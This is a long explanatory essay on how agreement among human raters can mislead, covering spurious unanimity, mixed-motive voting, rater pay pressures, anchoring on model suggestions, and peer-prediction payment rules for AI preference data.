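These results support the publisher's basic assumption that tastes overlap enough for one person's enjoyment to be evidence about another's. They don't establish how large the overlap is for short stories, so the figure of 0.8 remains a guess. A bigger panel also doesn't make a divided public easier to please. If readers divide 60 to 40, the publisher can become almost certain that most prefer A and will still be wrong about four readers in ten when recommending it. The participants in the film study also had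 no reason to favour one film over another. If they had all owned shares in the same film, averaging their ratings would have cancelled out their individual quirks but kept their shared bias.

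## Can raters agree only because their differences cancel out?

According to the Pareto principle, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, a group should choose A over B if every member prefers A. The weak form applies only when everyone strictly prefers A. The strong form also applies when some members are indifferent, as long as at least one prefers A and nobody prefers B. A publisher who prints story A because every rater chose it is relying on the principle. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) argues that the principle is much too broad, though he notes that philosophers have rarely criticised it.

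*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) illustrates the problem with an example in which two gentlemen agree to fight a duel at dawn, although either can back down. Each man values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5, so he wants to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is better than five in six, or about 83 per cent. Each man puts his own chance at 85 per cent or more. At exactly 85 per cent, the duel is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 to him, slightly more than the 0 he assigns to no duel.

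Only one of them can win, so they can't both be right about the odds. If they agreed on any odds, at least one man would back down. Whoever wins, the two men's values average −2, so an observer who gave them equal weight would prefer no duel regardless of who was the better shot. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity, meaning that people agree on a choice because their differences in belief and in values cancel out. Gilboa and colleagues say only that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, not that somebody should stop it.

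### Two readers and a kidnapping

Raters can do the same thing when nobody's life is at risk. In this constructed example, the publisher shows Helen and Marcus two chapters from a travel book. Chapter A describes the author's escape from kidnappers, and chapter B describes a quiet week in a harbour town. Helen is 90 per cent sure that the escape happened. She loves true adventures and feels cheated by invented ones. Marcus is 90 per cent sure that the author made it up. He enjoys tall stories but is uncomfortable reading about somebody's real ordeal for fun.

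Suppose chapter A is worth 1 to each of them if it is what they hope and −2 if it isn't, while chapter B is worth 0. Then A has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 for Helen and Marcus alike, so both choose it.

Neither Helen nor Marcus has a stake, and both read carefully and answered honestly. They even meet the definition of a shared preference, because each chose A for what they value in it. But their agreement depends on neither of them finding out the truth. If the publisher prints "a true story" on the cover, Marcus will switch to B, and if it prints "a novel", Helen will. If both instead became less sure, and thought there was an even chance that the escape was real, A would be worth −0.5 to each of them and they would agree on B.

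A bigger panel would not reveal that the readers have different reasons. Fifty readers like Helen and fifty like Marcus would all vote for A. The publisher could correctly infer that most such readers would pick A today, but not that they like the same thing about the chapter or would still pick it after reading a newspaper interview with the author.

### Why such agreement may carry no weight

In Mongin's example, an international organisation offers to pay for a bridge between a poor, traditional country and its rich, fast-changing neighbour. Some people in the poor country want the bridge because they think it will bring in a flood of foreign goods and customs that will sweep away a backward way of life. The rest love their traditions and expect the bridge to add a little convenience without threatening them, because they think their country is too small to attract much foreign business.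 Everybody wants the bridge, but Mongin thinks the organisation should not use that agreement to justify building it.

He starts from the claim that anyone deciding for a group needs reasons for the decision. In his view, the bare fact that people prefer A isn't such a reason, so the reasons must come from whatever led people to prefer A. If those reasons contradict each other, the decision-maker can't adopt them all, and the Pareto principle provides no way to choose between them. The unanimous preference therefore gives no reason for or against the bridge, though an observer who sides with one camp may well support it.

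The argument's weak point is the claim that a preference is not a reason. Mongin defends it by arguing that a taste for books does not entitle anyone to more public libraries, even when everybody shares it. That is persuasive about public money but less so about a publisher, for whom readers' demand for a story is most of the reason to print it. A narrower point still holds, which is that the publisher should want to know whether readers would still want the story once they knew what it was.

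Mongin also separates preferences from votes. Strategic voters might unanimously elect a president even though some of them prefer another candidate. The Pareto principle doesn't apply to that election, since the voters didn't share a preference. Similarly, Owen voted for story A to earn his bonus and expressed no preference between the stories, so his agreement with Ruth wasn't spurious unanimity.

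Mongin proves that whenever two people hold different beliefs and rank two outcomes in opposite ways, they will agree on infinitely many pairs of options for opposite reasons. His proof assumes that people can face every conceivable option, however artificial, so it doesn't show how common spurious unanimity is among the few options that raters are actually given.

### The impossibility of averaging everything

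The conflict underlying the duel also arises in other cases. Metschl's *Agents in Discord. On Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty* gives a version of an example that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa published in 1968. Alice and Bob must choose between x and y, and the result depends on which of two situations they are in.

| | Chance of situation 1 | Value of x in situations 1 and 2 | Value of y in situations 1 and 2 | Expected value of x | Expected value of y |
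|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.20 | 10 and 3 | 1 and 6 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Bob | 0.70 | 2 and 9 | 9 and 2 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| Average of the two | 0.45 | 6 and 6 | 5 and 4 | 6.0 | 4.45 |

Alice and Bob both prefer y, but a mediator who averages their beliefs and, separately, their values will choose x, even though such averaging seems a fair way to represent them both.

A cleverer formula can't avoid this problem. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser published an impossibility theorem about it in 1979, and Mongin published another in 1995. Suppose that every member of a group chooses by expected value, as Alice and Bob do, and that the group must do the same, using one set of probabilities and one set of values. Suppose too that the group must follow every unanimous strict preference. If the members differ enough in both beliefs and values, the group can meet these demands only by taking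 its probabilities or its values entirely from one member. If it must also obey the strong form of the Pareto principle, it can't meet them at all.

The assumptions can't all be kept, and Mongin reports that most writers would drop the Pareto principle. He prefers his own argument from conflicting reasons because it doesn't require the group to choose by expected value. A publisher deciding between two chapters may feel no need for a single consistent set of beliefs and values, but it will need something like one to predict from past ratings which new chapters its readers would like.

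Gilboa and colleagues keep the demand for consistency but weaken the Pareto principle by applying it only to options whose probabilities everyone agrees on, which they call lotteries. If all members are indifferent between two lotteries, the group must be indifferent too. They prove that a group satisfies this condition if and only if its values are a weighted sum of the members' values and its probabilities are a weighted average of the members' probabilities.

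Surprisingly, a rule about undisputed probabilities determines what the group believes about disputed ones. The proof starts from events that everyone considers as likely as not. If all the members think a coin is fair, each is indifferent between winning a prize on heads and winning it on tails. The group must then be indifferent too, so it must also treat the coin as fair. Gilboa and colleagues show that if a group does this for every such event, its probabilities for all other events must also be a weighted average of its members' probabilities. The theorem doesn't fix the weights, and further conditions are needed to ensure that every member's weight is positive.

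With equal weights, the group gives each duellist an even chance and values the duel at −2 and Helen and Marcus's chapter A at −0.5. In both cases it overrules a unanimous choice, as Gilboa and colleagues intended. Metschl objects that this is a drastic treatment of unanimity, because a unanimous choice no longer counts in itself whenever beliefs differ. Metschl also objects that it leaves open when a group should respect such a choice.

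Averaging beliefs has another weakness, which Mongin demonstrates with an urn of many black balls and a few white ones. Say one ball in ten is white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer then asks each person whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who drew a white ball will reason that the other person probably drew a black one, making the total one, and will answer "odd" with 90 per cent confidence. If both people answer "odd", the observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the total is two and both answers are wrong.

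Averaging the two people's probabilities would give a 90 per cent probability of "odd" when the correct answer is certainly "even". This agreement is not spurious by the test of Gilboa and colleagues, because both people assign the same probability to the same event. They are wrong because each lacks the other's information, and they would correct themselves if they could share it. Raters who work separately are in a similar position, because keeping them apart protects their independence but also prevents each from learning what the others noticed.

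### Less drastic tests of unanimity

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed in 1990 that a preference should count only if it is robust. Metschl explains that this means the person would keep it under every other member's beliefs as well as their own. Helen's preference fails this test because chapter A would be worth −1.7 to her if she shared Marcus's belief that the escape is probably invented. A reader who would enjoy the chapter whether or not it was true would pass. The test is practical because a publisher can put it to raters as a question, although Metschl warns that people may see no point in reasoning from a belief they are convinced is false.

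Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and Schmeidler proposed a milder test in 2014, called no-betting Pareto. A unanimous preference counts if everyone affected would still have it under some single belief, even one that nobody holds. The agreement to duel fails this test because one man needs his own chance of winning to be above five in six, and the other needs that chance to be below one in six. Helen and Marcus's agreement on A also fails, since she chooses A only if the probability that the escape is true exceeds two thirds, and he does only if it is below one third.

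In another version of the case, Tom replaces Marcus. Tom likes true adventures as much as Helen does but is only 70 per cent sure that this one is true. He and Helen still disagree about the facts, so the 2004 condition does not apply to their choice. Under no-betting Pareto their agreement counts, because both would choose A at any probability above two thirds. This seems the better result, because Tom and Helen want the same thing from the chapter and their disagreement about the odds does not change what they choose.

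All these tests assume that raters are willing to commit to a judgment. The economists Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, consider people who withhold judgment because they can't settle on one probability. In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, worth 0 to both. The reform is worth 30 to Ann in one situation and −70 in the other, and for Bob the two values are reversed. Both think the chance of the first situation could be anything from 20 to 80 per cent.

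The reform is worth 10 to Ann at 80 per cent and 10 to Bob at 20 per cent, so neither will say that the status quo is at least as good. Under the rule that Kurata and Nakamura call the Pareto* principle, the group shouldn't say so either. But the average of the two politicians' values for the reform is −20 in both situations, so by that measure the status quo is better whatever the odds. Ann withholds judgement because of one end of the range and Bob because of the other, so their unanimity is spurious even though they hold the same beliefs.

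Kurata and Nakamura prove that, when members' values differ enough, the Pareto* principle forces a group to take its values from a single person unless all the people whose values it counts share one precise probability. They recommend applying the principle only where tastes do not conflict. There, it implies that the group may not discard any combination of its members' beliefs when it forms its own. Two raters who both tick "can't decide" may therefore have nothing in common, although an agreement score that includes this answer will count them as a match.

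### When everyone knows the facts

Mongin believes that unanimity can be spurious even without uncertainty. In a variant of his bridge example, everybody knows that the bridge will both destroy the traditional way of life and make poor people more comfortable. The cynics welcome the destruction but dislike the comfort, because they expect the poor to demand a say in politics once their lives improve. The sentimentalists want the comfort but regret the destruction. Each group thinks the bridge does more good than harm, so both support it.

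Mongin's case is weaker here than it was with the duel. When the bridge opens, nobody will be disappointed, because everyone gets what they expected and still thinks it worth having. Mongin himself says we should seriously consider a related principle, that a group should choose an option that makes every member better off. If the cynics and the sentimentalists judge their own welfare correctly, the bridge satisfies that principle. He can reply that an observer still has to decide whether the destruction is good or bad, and that reply is fair if the observer must defend the bridge to outsiders.

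Two readers who choose story A, one for its plot and the other for its prose, are in a milder version of this position. No new fact about A will make them disagree, but their agreement is a poor guide to whether they will agree on the next choice. If they compared A with a story that had a better plot and worse prose, they would probably disagree.

### Wolff's election

Differences in motive can also produce a misleading majority. Wolff (1994), in *Democratic Voting and the Mixed-Motivation Problem*, imagined an election in which option A serves the interests of 40 per cent of voters and option B serves the other 60 per cent. In each group, 80 per cent believe that B is better for the common good and 20 per cent believe that A is. The voters who would gain from A vote for their own interest, while those who would gain from B vote for what they believe is the common good.

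A receives all the votes of the first group (40 per cent of the total) and a fifth of the votes of the second (12 per cent). It wins with 52 per cent, although it serves a minority and only one voter in five believes it is for the common good.

A badly worded question could mislead the publisher in the same way. Suppose it asks 100 readers which of two stories is better. The 40 who enjoyed A more think the question is about their own enjoyment. The 60 who enjoyed B more think it is about what readers in general would like, and 12 of them wrongly guess A. Story A wins by 52 to 48, and the publisher announces that most readers prefer it. Voting by judgement is probably not rare. *Unveiling the vote*, an article on the secret ballot, cites some evidence that voters often follow their judgement rather than a preference based on their own interests.

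Berndt Rasmussen (2013), in *Democracy and the Common Good*, replies that Wolff blamed the wrong assumption. She shows that mixed motives do no harm by themselves. She starts with an election in which everyone votes for their own interest and has the same amount at stake, so the option that serves the majority wins. Voters then switch, one at a time, to voting for the common good, which she takes here to mean the majority's interest. If they identify it correctly, each switch either leaves the count unchanged or adds a vote for the option that was already winning, so that option wins however many voters have switched.

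Berndt Rasmussen argues that the problem comes from the fifth of the voters who are mistaken. She supports this with a second election, in which everybody votes for their own interest. A fifth of the 60 per cent who would gain from B wrongly think they would gain from A, so A again gets 52 per cent, even though all the voters have the same kind of motive. Keith Graham had already replied to Wolff in *Voting and motivation* (1996), and she describes his analysis as similar to hers.

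Her proof establishes that the result requires mistakes, but not her further claim that mixed motives are irrelevant, because in her second election only the people who would gain from B make mistakes. If a fifth of each group misjudged their own interest, B would win by 56 to 44. If everyone voted for the common good with Wolff's distribution of opinions, B would win by 80 to 20. Wolff spreads the mistaken opinions evenly across both groups, and A wins only because the mixture of motives makes those mistakes affect only one group's votes. The people who would gain from A ignore their opinions about the common good, while the people who would gain from B vote on theirs.

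Wolff seems to have recognized the role of error. Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* quotes him as saying the key assumption is that "morally motivated individuals can make a mistake about what morality ...". The disagreement is therefore smaller than it looks, and a publisher can try to correct mistaken guesses about other readers or word the question so that nobody has to guess.

The example also depends on motives being correlated with interests. If half of each group voted for its own interest and half for the common good, A would get only 30 per cent. A modest rate of error also cannot produce a landslide. For A to reach 90 per cent with Wolff's two groups, five in six of the people who would gain from B would have to be mistaken. His problem is a reason to distrust narrow majorities, especially when one option's supporters are more likely than the other's to have a stake in it. Spurious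 unanimity is more worrying in this respect, because it can produce agreement of 100 per cent.

Berndt Rasmussen's reassurance is also limited to people who vote for their own interest or the common interest. She says it can fail if voters pursue something else, such as their family's interest or the promotion of beauty. It doesn't cover Daniel, who judged what would sell, or Owen, who judged what would earn him a bonus.

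### When the reasons can stay private

Insisting on shared reasons has drawbacks, and some agreements seem good without them. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, thinks whether agreement needs shared reasons depends on whose decision it is. He describes two people who would share the profits of an investment equally. It will return ten times their money if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise, so it is worth making only if its chance of success is above 10 per cent. One investor gives the first event a 90 per cent chance and the second a 10 per cent chance, while the other reverses these figures. Both therefore put the chance of success at 9 per cent and want to decline.

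If they pool their opinions on each event separately, they get 50 per cent for both events and a 25 per cent chance of success, which makes the investment excellent. Nehring still thinks they should decline, because the money is theirs and each has heard the other's opinion and been unmoved by it. He says a pluralist would defend their choice on the grounds that reasonable people can disagree about probabilities, so the disagreement isn't evidence that anyone is irrational. A liberal would defend it on the grounds that people have a right to make mistakes with what belongs to them. Nehring calls this a situation of shared self-interest.

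Nehring then turns the investors into trustees who manage the money for a child. The trustees are not entitled to have their own preferences satisfied, and their opinions matter only as information about what would be best for the child. Since the two events are independent, the trustees' opinions about each event contain all the relevant information, and their reaching the same conclusion adds nothing. He therefore thinks that this group, which has a shared responsibility, may rightly invest even though both members would decline.

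The conclusion depends on how the trustees combine their opinions. Nehring points out that if they took the geometric mean (the square root of 0.9 × 0.1), they would get 30 per cent for each event and 9 per cent for success, and would decline after all. The example shows that trustees have to look at the reasons, but not that the reasons will lead them to invest.

The same pattern can appear in peer review. Suppose a journal accepts papers that are valid, new and interesting. One referee finds a paper valid and new but dull, another finds it new and interesting but invalid, and the third finds it valid and interesting but not new. All three recommend rejection. Yet for each criterion, two of the three referees think the paper meets it, so an editor who followed the majority on each would accept it. Requiring more than two thirds of the referees to agree that the paper meets each criterion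 would prevent this conflict. But Nehring proves that if a decision depends on at least five criteria, none of which is necessary or sufficient by itself, any method of settling the criteria separately will sometimes contradict a unanimous verdict, unless it lets one person decide.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a broader case for leaving reasons open in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). Judges and citizens often agree on a result, or on a fairly specific rule, while disagreeing about the theory behind it. For example, one person may support protecting an endangered species because they feel a duty to nature, and another because the species might yield a medicine. Sunstein valued such agreements because they save a great deal of time and let people with deep disagreements settle practical matters without first refuting one another's convictions. He did not claim that such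 agreements must be correct.

Sunstein's argument is strongest where the reasons merely differ. Someone who protects a species out of duty has no cause to mind if it also turns out to be useful. The argument is weaker for Helen and Marcus, because the fact that would please one of them would disappoint the other. His reason for not pressing people about their deepest principles also doesn't extend to questions that somebody can look up, such as whether a kidnapping took place.

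### Which rating tasks need reasons?

A book club choosing its next book is a clear case of shared self-interest. The people who vote will do the reading, and if they all want the same book, they needn't explain why. Helen and Marcus could reasonably choose the kidnapping story for their own club, though it would be kind to tell them whether it was true. The closest role for raters in training an AI system is the mini-legislature, whose members have authority to decide. The comparison holds only if the members are deciding for themselves or represent the people affected.

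Referees, moderators who apply a content policy and experts who check medical answers all give verdicts that affect other people, so a unanimous overall score isn't enough. The person who collects the ratings should ask for a judgement on each criterion, because three raters who reject an answer for three different faults haven't confirmed any of those faults. Many of the people whose ratings train language models are closer to these raters than to the book club, since they choose between answers that somebody else will read.

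Surveys of taste fall between the two. When the publisher asks a sample of readers which chapter they enjoyed more, their reasons for enjoying it can stay private, as Sunstein would wish. But their beliefs about the chapter matter, because the customers they represent will eventually learn whether the escape was real. The publisher should find out whether it was and tell Helen and Marcus before they vote. If the escape did happen, Helen will choose A and Marcus will choose B. Their agreement score will fall, but the ratings will better predict how readers will respond to the published book.

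## What do pay and a stake in the result do to ratings?

Most people who rate outputs for AI developers are paid workers, usually with no stake in which output wins. Pay can still make them agree with one another, since workers who want to keep the job have a reason to learn which answers the employer will accept and give those.

### Guessing what the requester wants

Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, studied this kind of work on three online platforms in Venezuela and at an outsourcing company in Argentina. They read 210 sets of task instructions and carried out 55 interviews with workers, managers and requesters (the people who commission the ratings).

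Some of the instructions contained threats. One requester told raters "We value your individual opinion" and then threatened to ban, and withhold pay from, anyone who gave low-quality answers. The requester may have meant only careless answers, since the same instructions advised tired raters to stop and come back later. But workers on these platforms had no way to send requesters feedback. A rater who can't tell what would make an opinion low-quality is safest giving the answer they expect most people to give.

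A Venezuelan worker whom Miceli and Posada call Gonzalo had to label hateful posts on social media. He said that requesters marked his work as wrong if they did not consider a post hateful. He gave the example of a post demanding that Latinos be kicked out, which he thought a Latino would consider hateful but requesters would not. If ten raters in Gonzalo's position all learn to label that post harmless, their labels agree because they all follow the requester's opinion.

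Workers at the Argentine company seem to have deferred more willingly. Most said they would go along with the requester if they were unsure about an instruction, since the requester knew what the system was for and how it would make money. Their managers encouraged them to think about what the client might want. When one client asked for vehicle names in "neutral Spanish", workers and managers debated which words the client would consider neutral, so any agreement they reached was a shared guess about the client's judgement.

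Raters are sometimes right to defer to the requester. Gonzalo's task was what Röttger and colleagues call prescriptive, so he was supposed to apply the requester's standard. His labels would mislead only someone who took them as evidence of what people in Venezuela find hateful. The threat attached to "your individual opinion" is more troubling because it discourages raters from giving the opinion the requester asked for.

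Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers on annotation published between 2020 and 2025. They conclude that in poorer countries the threat of non-payment forces workers to suppress their own view and guess what the requester wants, which they call "performative alignment". They cite three studies for this, including Miceli and Posada's and *Whose AI Dream?* by Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022). Wang and colleagues interviewed 25 raters, 10 industry experts and 12 AI practitioners in India and concluded that the interests and priorities of people higher up dictate raters' work, which is a broader claim than one about lost wages. Julian Posada and Ding Wang also co-wrote the review, so it is not fully independent of their studies.

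The interviews are good evidence that the pressure exists, but they can't show how often it changes an answer, and Munir and colleagues give no estimate. Miceli and Posada recruited platform workers through Facebook and Discord groups, then through earlier interviewees. They acknowledge that this favours workers from similar social circles, who may share the same complaints.

In their review, Munir and colleagues report that volunteers are often more accurate than paid workers on specialised material, and they attribute this to the volunteers' interest in the work. Elsewhere, however, they cite one of the same studies as evidence that people with direct experience of a subject do better than paid crowdworkers. If the volunteers also knew more, their accuracy may have had little to do with pay. On questions of taste rather than accuracy, a well-informed volunteer may be no more typical of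 the public than a paid worker.

The way raters earn their money may matter more than whether they earn any. Munir and colleagues argue that payment per item rewards speed, and that extreme time pressure produces safe, generic answers. Such answers would tend to match. They recommend paying for time instead, which would remove the reward for haste but not the fear of a ban. (Economists have also designed payment rules meant to make honest answers the most profitable ones.)

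### Hiring people who already agree

A developer can get the same agreement without anyone hiding an opinion by hiring raters who already hold the opinions it wants, as OpenAI did with its 75 per cent threshold for InstructGPT's raters. Coyne adds that OpenAI's researchers also scored the answers candidates wrote to sensitive prompts, and answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. The raters' agreement therefore had at least two sources besides the outputs they were comparing.

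A hypothetical example shows how strongly screening can favour raters who share the designers' taste. Suppose 40 per cent of candidates share that taste and match the designers' choices 85 per cent of the time, while the other 60 per cent have a different taste and match them 60 per cent of the time. Each candidate judges 20 test pairs, and the developer hires those who match the designers on at least 15. About 93 per cent of the first group and 13 per cent of the second will pass. About 83 per cent of the people hired will therefore share the designers' taste, compared with 40 per cent of candidates.

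If everyone in the designers' group chose A for a new pair and everyone in the other group chose B, three raters drawn at random from the candidates would all choose A about 6 per cent of the time. Three drawn from the people hired would do so about 58 per cent of the time, and each would be giving an honest opinion. InstructGPT's threshold was soft, and the researchers weighed it against other criteria, so the real screening was probably less severe.

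Anthropic, another AI developer, took a different approach in research also published in 2022. Coyne quotes its researchers as saying they did not filter workers by agreement, apart from banning a few whose work was very poor. They chose raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. They hoped diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking. But they also kept a chat channel open for hard cases, which Coyne thinks diluted the raters' judgement with the researchers'.

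Screening can also favour people who share the existing raters' opinion instead of the designers'. Munir and colleagues say selection in this field relies on rough measures such as past accuracy, speed and low disagreement with other raters. Dropping people for disagreeing with their peers will raise a project's agreement score even if the remaining raters read no more carefully than before.

How much the choice of panel matters depends on the material. Munir and colleagues cite work on a system that predicts how different "juries" of raters would judge a comment. Changing the make-up of the jury altered 14 per cent of the decisions about toxicity. A developer who wanted to know where the choice of raters had created the consensus could concentrate on those comments.

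### Five raters and one suggestion

Raters may agree because they all saw the same hint, even when they have nothing to gain from agreeing. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this in an experiment with 410 online workers and more than 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 quotations from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people read each quotation and chose which of 20 labels applied, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends.

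The control group saw only the quotations. Other groups also saw labels that GPT-4 had suggested, either as a list, as a list described as coming from AI, or as highlighted answers in the form. Schroeder and colleagues calculated the share of GPT-4's labels that the raters also chose.

| Raters choosing the label | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
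| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Unanimity was most common when the suggested answers were already highlighted. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not put them off.

The suggestions also changed what the conversations seemed to be about. A majority of raters found people "basing decisions on data" in 4 of the 200 quotations without the suggestions, and in 19 when they saw GPT-4's list. A health official who read the second set of labels would think that data had persuaded many more New Yorkers.

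The raters still seem to have thought about their answers. They spent 66 to 79 seconds per quotation, against 54 for the control group, although some of that time went on an extra question about the quality of the suggestions. They also did no worse on questions testing their understanding of the task. The unaided raters had 20 labels to remember and may have overlooked some that GPT-4 correctly suggested. The experiment can't separate this from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, because there was no independent record of the correct labels.

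Labels from raters who had seen GPT-4's suggestions could no longer serve as a test of GPT-4, however. Schroeder and colleagues measured performance by F1 score, which combines the share of correct labels a model finds with the share of its own labels that are correct, with 1 as a perfect match. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided raters and 0.79 against those who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when raters saw its suggestions. The two models scored 0.62 against each other, higher than either scored against the unaided raters, so using one model to check the other would have given false reassurance.

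Agreement is weaker evidence when raters accept a suggestion without further thought, and the publisher's model gives some idea of how much weaker. Suppose a note beside the two stories says "Suggested choice: A", whichever story readers prefer, and each rater independently has an even chance of accepting it without further thought. The others judge by taste as before. Each rater now says A with probability 0.9 if H is true and 0.6 if H is false, so the likelihood ratio for three votes for A falls from 64 to about 3.4. If most readers prefer B, all three raters would still choose A less than 1 per cent of the time without the note and about 22 per cent of the time with it.

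Schroeder and colleagues warn that crowdworkers may be especially open to suggestion, and that specialists or people with ties to the community might resist it better. Newer models than the ones they used may also make better suggestions, which would make accepting them more sensible but wouldn't make the raters more independent. Hints can also come from other workers. Some of the Venezuelan workers whom Miceli and Posada interviewed shared guides that colleagues had written on how to answer the tasks.

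### Could raters share a bad day?

Shared working conditions might have a similar effect, although the evidence is much thinner. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under sustained stress may come to prefer different answers than they would when rested. They use the term "rater state" for a person's mood, attention and self-control during the work. Raters on the same project may have the same workload and read the same distressing material, so their states could shift together.

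Their argument starts from the formula that developers commonly use to turn comparisons into scores. Suppose a rater in state *s* gives answers *y* and *y′* the private scores *r*(*y*, *s*) and *r*(*y′*, *s*). The probability of choosing *y* is then:

p = σ(r(y, s) − r(y′, s))

Here σ is a function that turns a difference between scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and the probability rises towards 100 per cent as the score of *y* rises above the other score. The reward model learns from the average of these probabilities over all the states that raters were in.

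In a made-up example, *y* is an effusively comforting answer and *y′* is a plainer one. Rested raters score *y* 0.4 lower than *y′* and choose it 40 per cent of the time. Strained raters score *y* 1.1 higher and choose it 75 per cent of the time. If half the labels come from strained raters, *y* wins about 58 per cent of the comparisons, although rested raters prefer *y′*. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would only make the developer more certain of the 58 per cent.

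This would happen even if the raters' states were independent, provided that strain pushed most of them in the same direction. If the raters also became strained at the same times, the effective number of raters would fall as well. If strain instead pushed people in random directions, much of its influence would average out.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis, with predictions and a plan for a pilot study. They don't claim to have shown that strain has altered any existing model's training. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate content or label harmful material, and that less is known about people who rank answers. People who rank answers could bring strain from moderating or labeling if they do that work too, or the answers they rank could cause it.

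The idea will be hard to test because preference datasets seldom record raters' workload, breaks or earlier tasks. The proposed audit would look for signs such as unusually intense emotional validation in the answers of publicly available models, but a model could have learned that style elsewhere in its training. A more direct test would have the same raters judge the same pairs of answers both when rested and when tired.

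### When raters have a side

A rater's employer may have a stake in the result even if the rater has none. Miceli and Posada describe a technology company that paid workers to compare its search engine's results with a competitor's. The workers would have earned no more if the company's engine won, but any who tried to guess which result the company wanted could easily have done so.

In figure skating, raters' loyalties are easier to see because every judge has a nationality. The economist Eric Zitzewitz reported in 2006 that judges in winter sports gave athletes from their own country higher marks than the rest of the panel did for the same performances. He also found that the bias varied with the importance of the event and the amount of outside scrutiny, which is hard to explain as an honest preference for the style of skating taught at home. Ski jumping judges tended to compensate for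 a colleague's bias, but in figure skating he found signs of bloc judging and vote trading, in which judges support one another's favourites.

Vote trading is especially damaging because it can make judges with opposed stakes agree. When A's agent and B's agent both chose A, the likelihood ratio was 11. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that they agreed to choose A this time and a client of B's agent next time. The ratio for two votes for A then drops to about 1.7, because B's agent may have voted against her own client in return for something the publisher can't see.

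The International Skating Union tried to break up such deals after vote-trading scandals at the 1998 and 2002 Winter Olympics. It stopped revealing which judge had given which mark, so that judges could not easily check whether a partner had kept a bargain. In a second study, published in 2014, Zitzewitz found that the advantage of having a compatriot on the panel had increased slightly after the reforms. This measure combines the compatriot's own favouritism with any votes gained by trading, so it can't show how each one changed. One plausible reason for the increase is that anonymity also prevented journalists and the public from identifying biased judges.

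Public AI leaderboards have a similar problem with many more raters. Some rank language models by asking visitors which of two answers is better, without naming the models. Like people who post hotel reviews, these visitors needn't disclose a stake in the result. In 2025, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported an offline simulation of Chatbot Arena, then the best-known site of this kind, in which roughly a thousand dishonest votes could change the rankings if the site lacked adequate defences. The simulation tested what voters with a stake could do and did not count dishonest votes actually cast on the site.

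### When paid raters speak for themselves

Paid raters often don't agree closely, which suggests that fear of non-payment doesn't usually make them all give one expected answer. For example, agreement was not close in the group that Röttger and colleagues asked for its own opinion of hateful posts, and the online workers in Schroeder's experiment showed low to medium agreement in a trial without suggestions. This is only weak evidence of honesty, however, because people also disagree when they are careless or make different guesses about what the requester wants.

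Ratings are better evidence of raters' own views when they vary with the raters' lives. Munir and colleagues cite research in which raters were more likely to flag hate speech aimed at their own racial group. They also cite a study of crowdsourced ratings from India, in which women and men perceived the safety of public places differently. If everyone had been reporting the same guess about what the requester wanted, these differences should have largely disappeared. The differences show that raters' own experience had some influence on the ratings, though raters may still have softened unwelcome opinions.

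People often have strong personal reactions to hate speech and street safety. A rater choosing between two polite explanations of a tax form may care very little which is better, and has less reason to resist giving the answer the company seems to want. The findings about hate speech therefore may not apply to all the comparisons used in RLHF.

The terms of the job also affect whether raters give their own opinions. If a publisher paid Ruth a flat fee and rejected only ratings done without reading the stories, she would have little reason to hide her taste. Gonzalo expected requesters to reject his work for disagreeing with them, and under those terms even a rater with strong opinions may learn to hide those opinions.

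## Can rules make honest rating the best choice?

Gonzalo expected to lose money if he gave his own opinion. A different payment rule might have made honesty his most profitable choice. Such a rule is hard to design for questions of taste, because the publisher has no answer key and can only compare raters with one another. Payment rules that use these comparisons to reward honesty are called peer prediction. Their designers treat rating as a game in which each rater's earnings depend on what the other raters do.

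### A bonus for matching

The simplest rule, which Owen worked under, pays a bonus when two raters give the same answer. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) calls this rule output agreement.

In a constructed example, Owen and another rater judge many pairs of stories. The publisher puts one story on the left and the other on the right at random, and pays each rater 1 for every match. Two raters who read the stories and answer honestly match 70 per cent of the time. The longer story is on the left half the time, and length has nothing to do with which story people enjoy. Owen's average bonus per pair is then:

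| What Owen does | Other rater is honest | Other rater always picks left | Other rater always picks the longer story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and answers honestly | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always picks left | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Always picks the longer story | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

In an equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. Honest rating is an equilibrium here, because Owen's reward would drop from 0.7 to 0.5 if he stopped reading while the other rater carried on. But it is also an equilibrium for both raters to always pick left, or for both to always pick the longer story. Either way, they earn 1.0 each without having to read. If the time and effort of reading a pair are worth more than 0.2 to Owen, he will stop reading even with an honest partner.

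Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) point out in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that peer prediction always has equilibria in which the answers carry no information. If nobody else's answers depend on what they read, a rater has no reason to base his own on what he reads.

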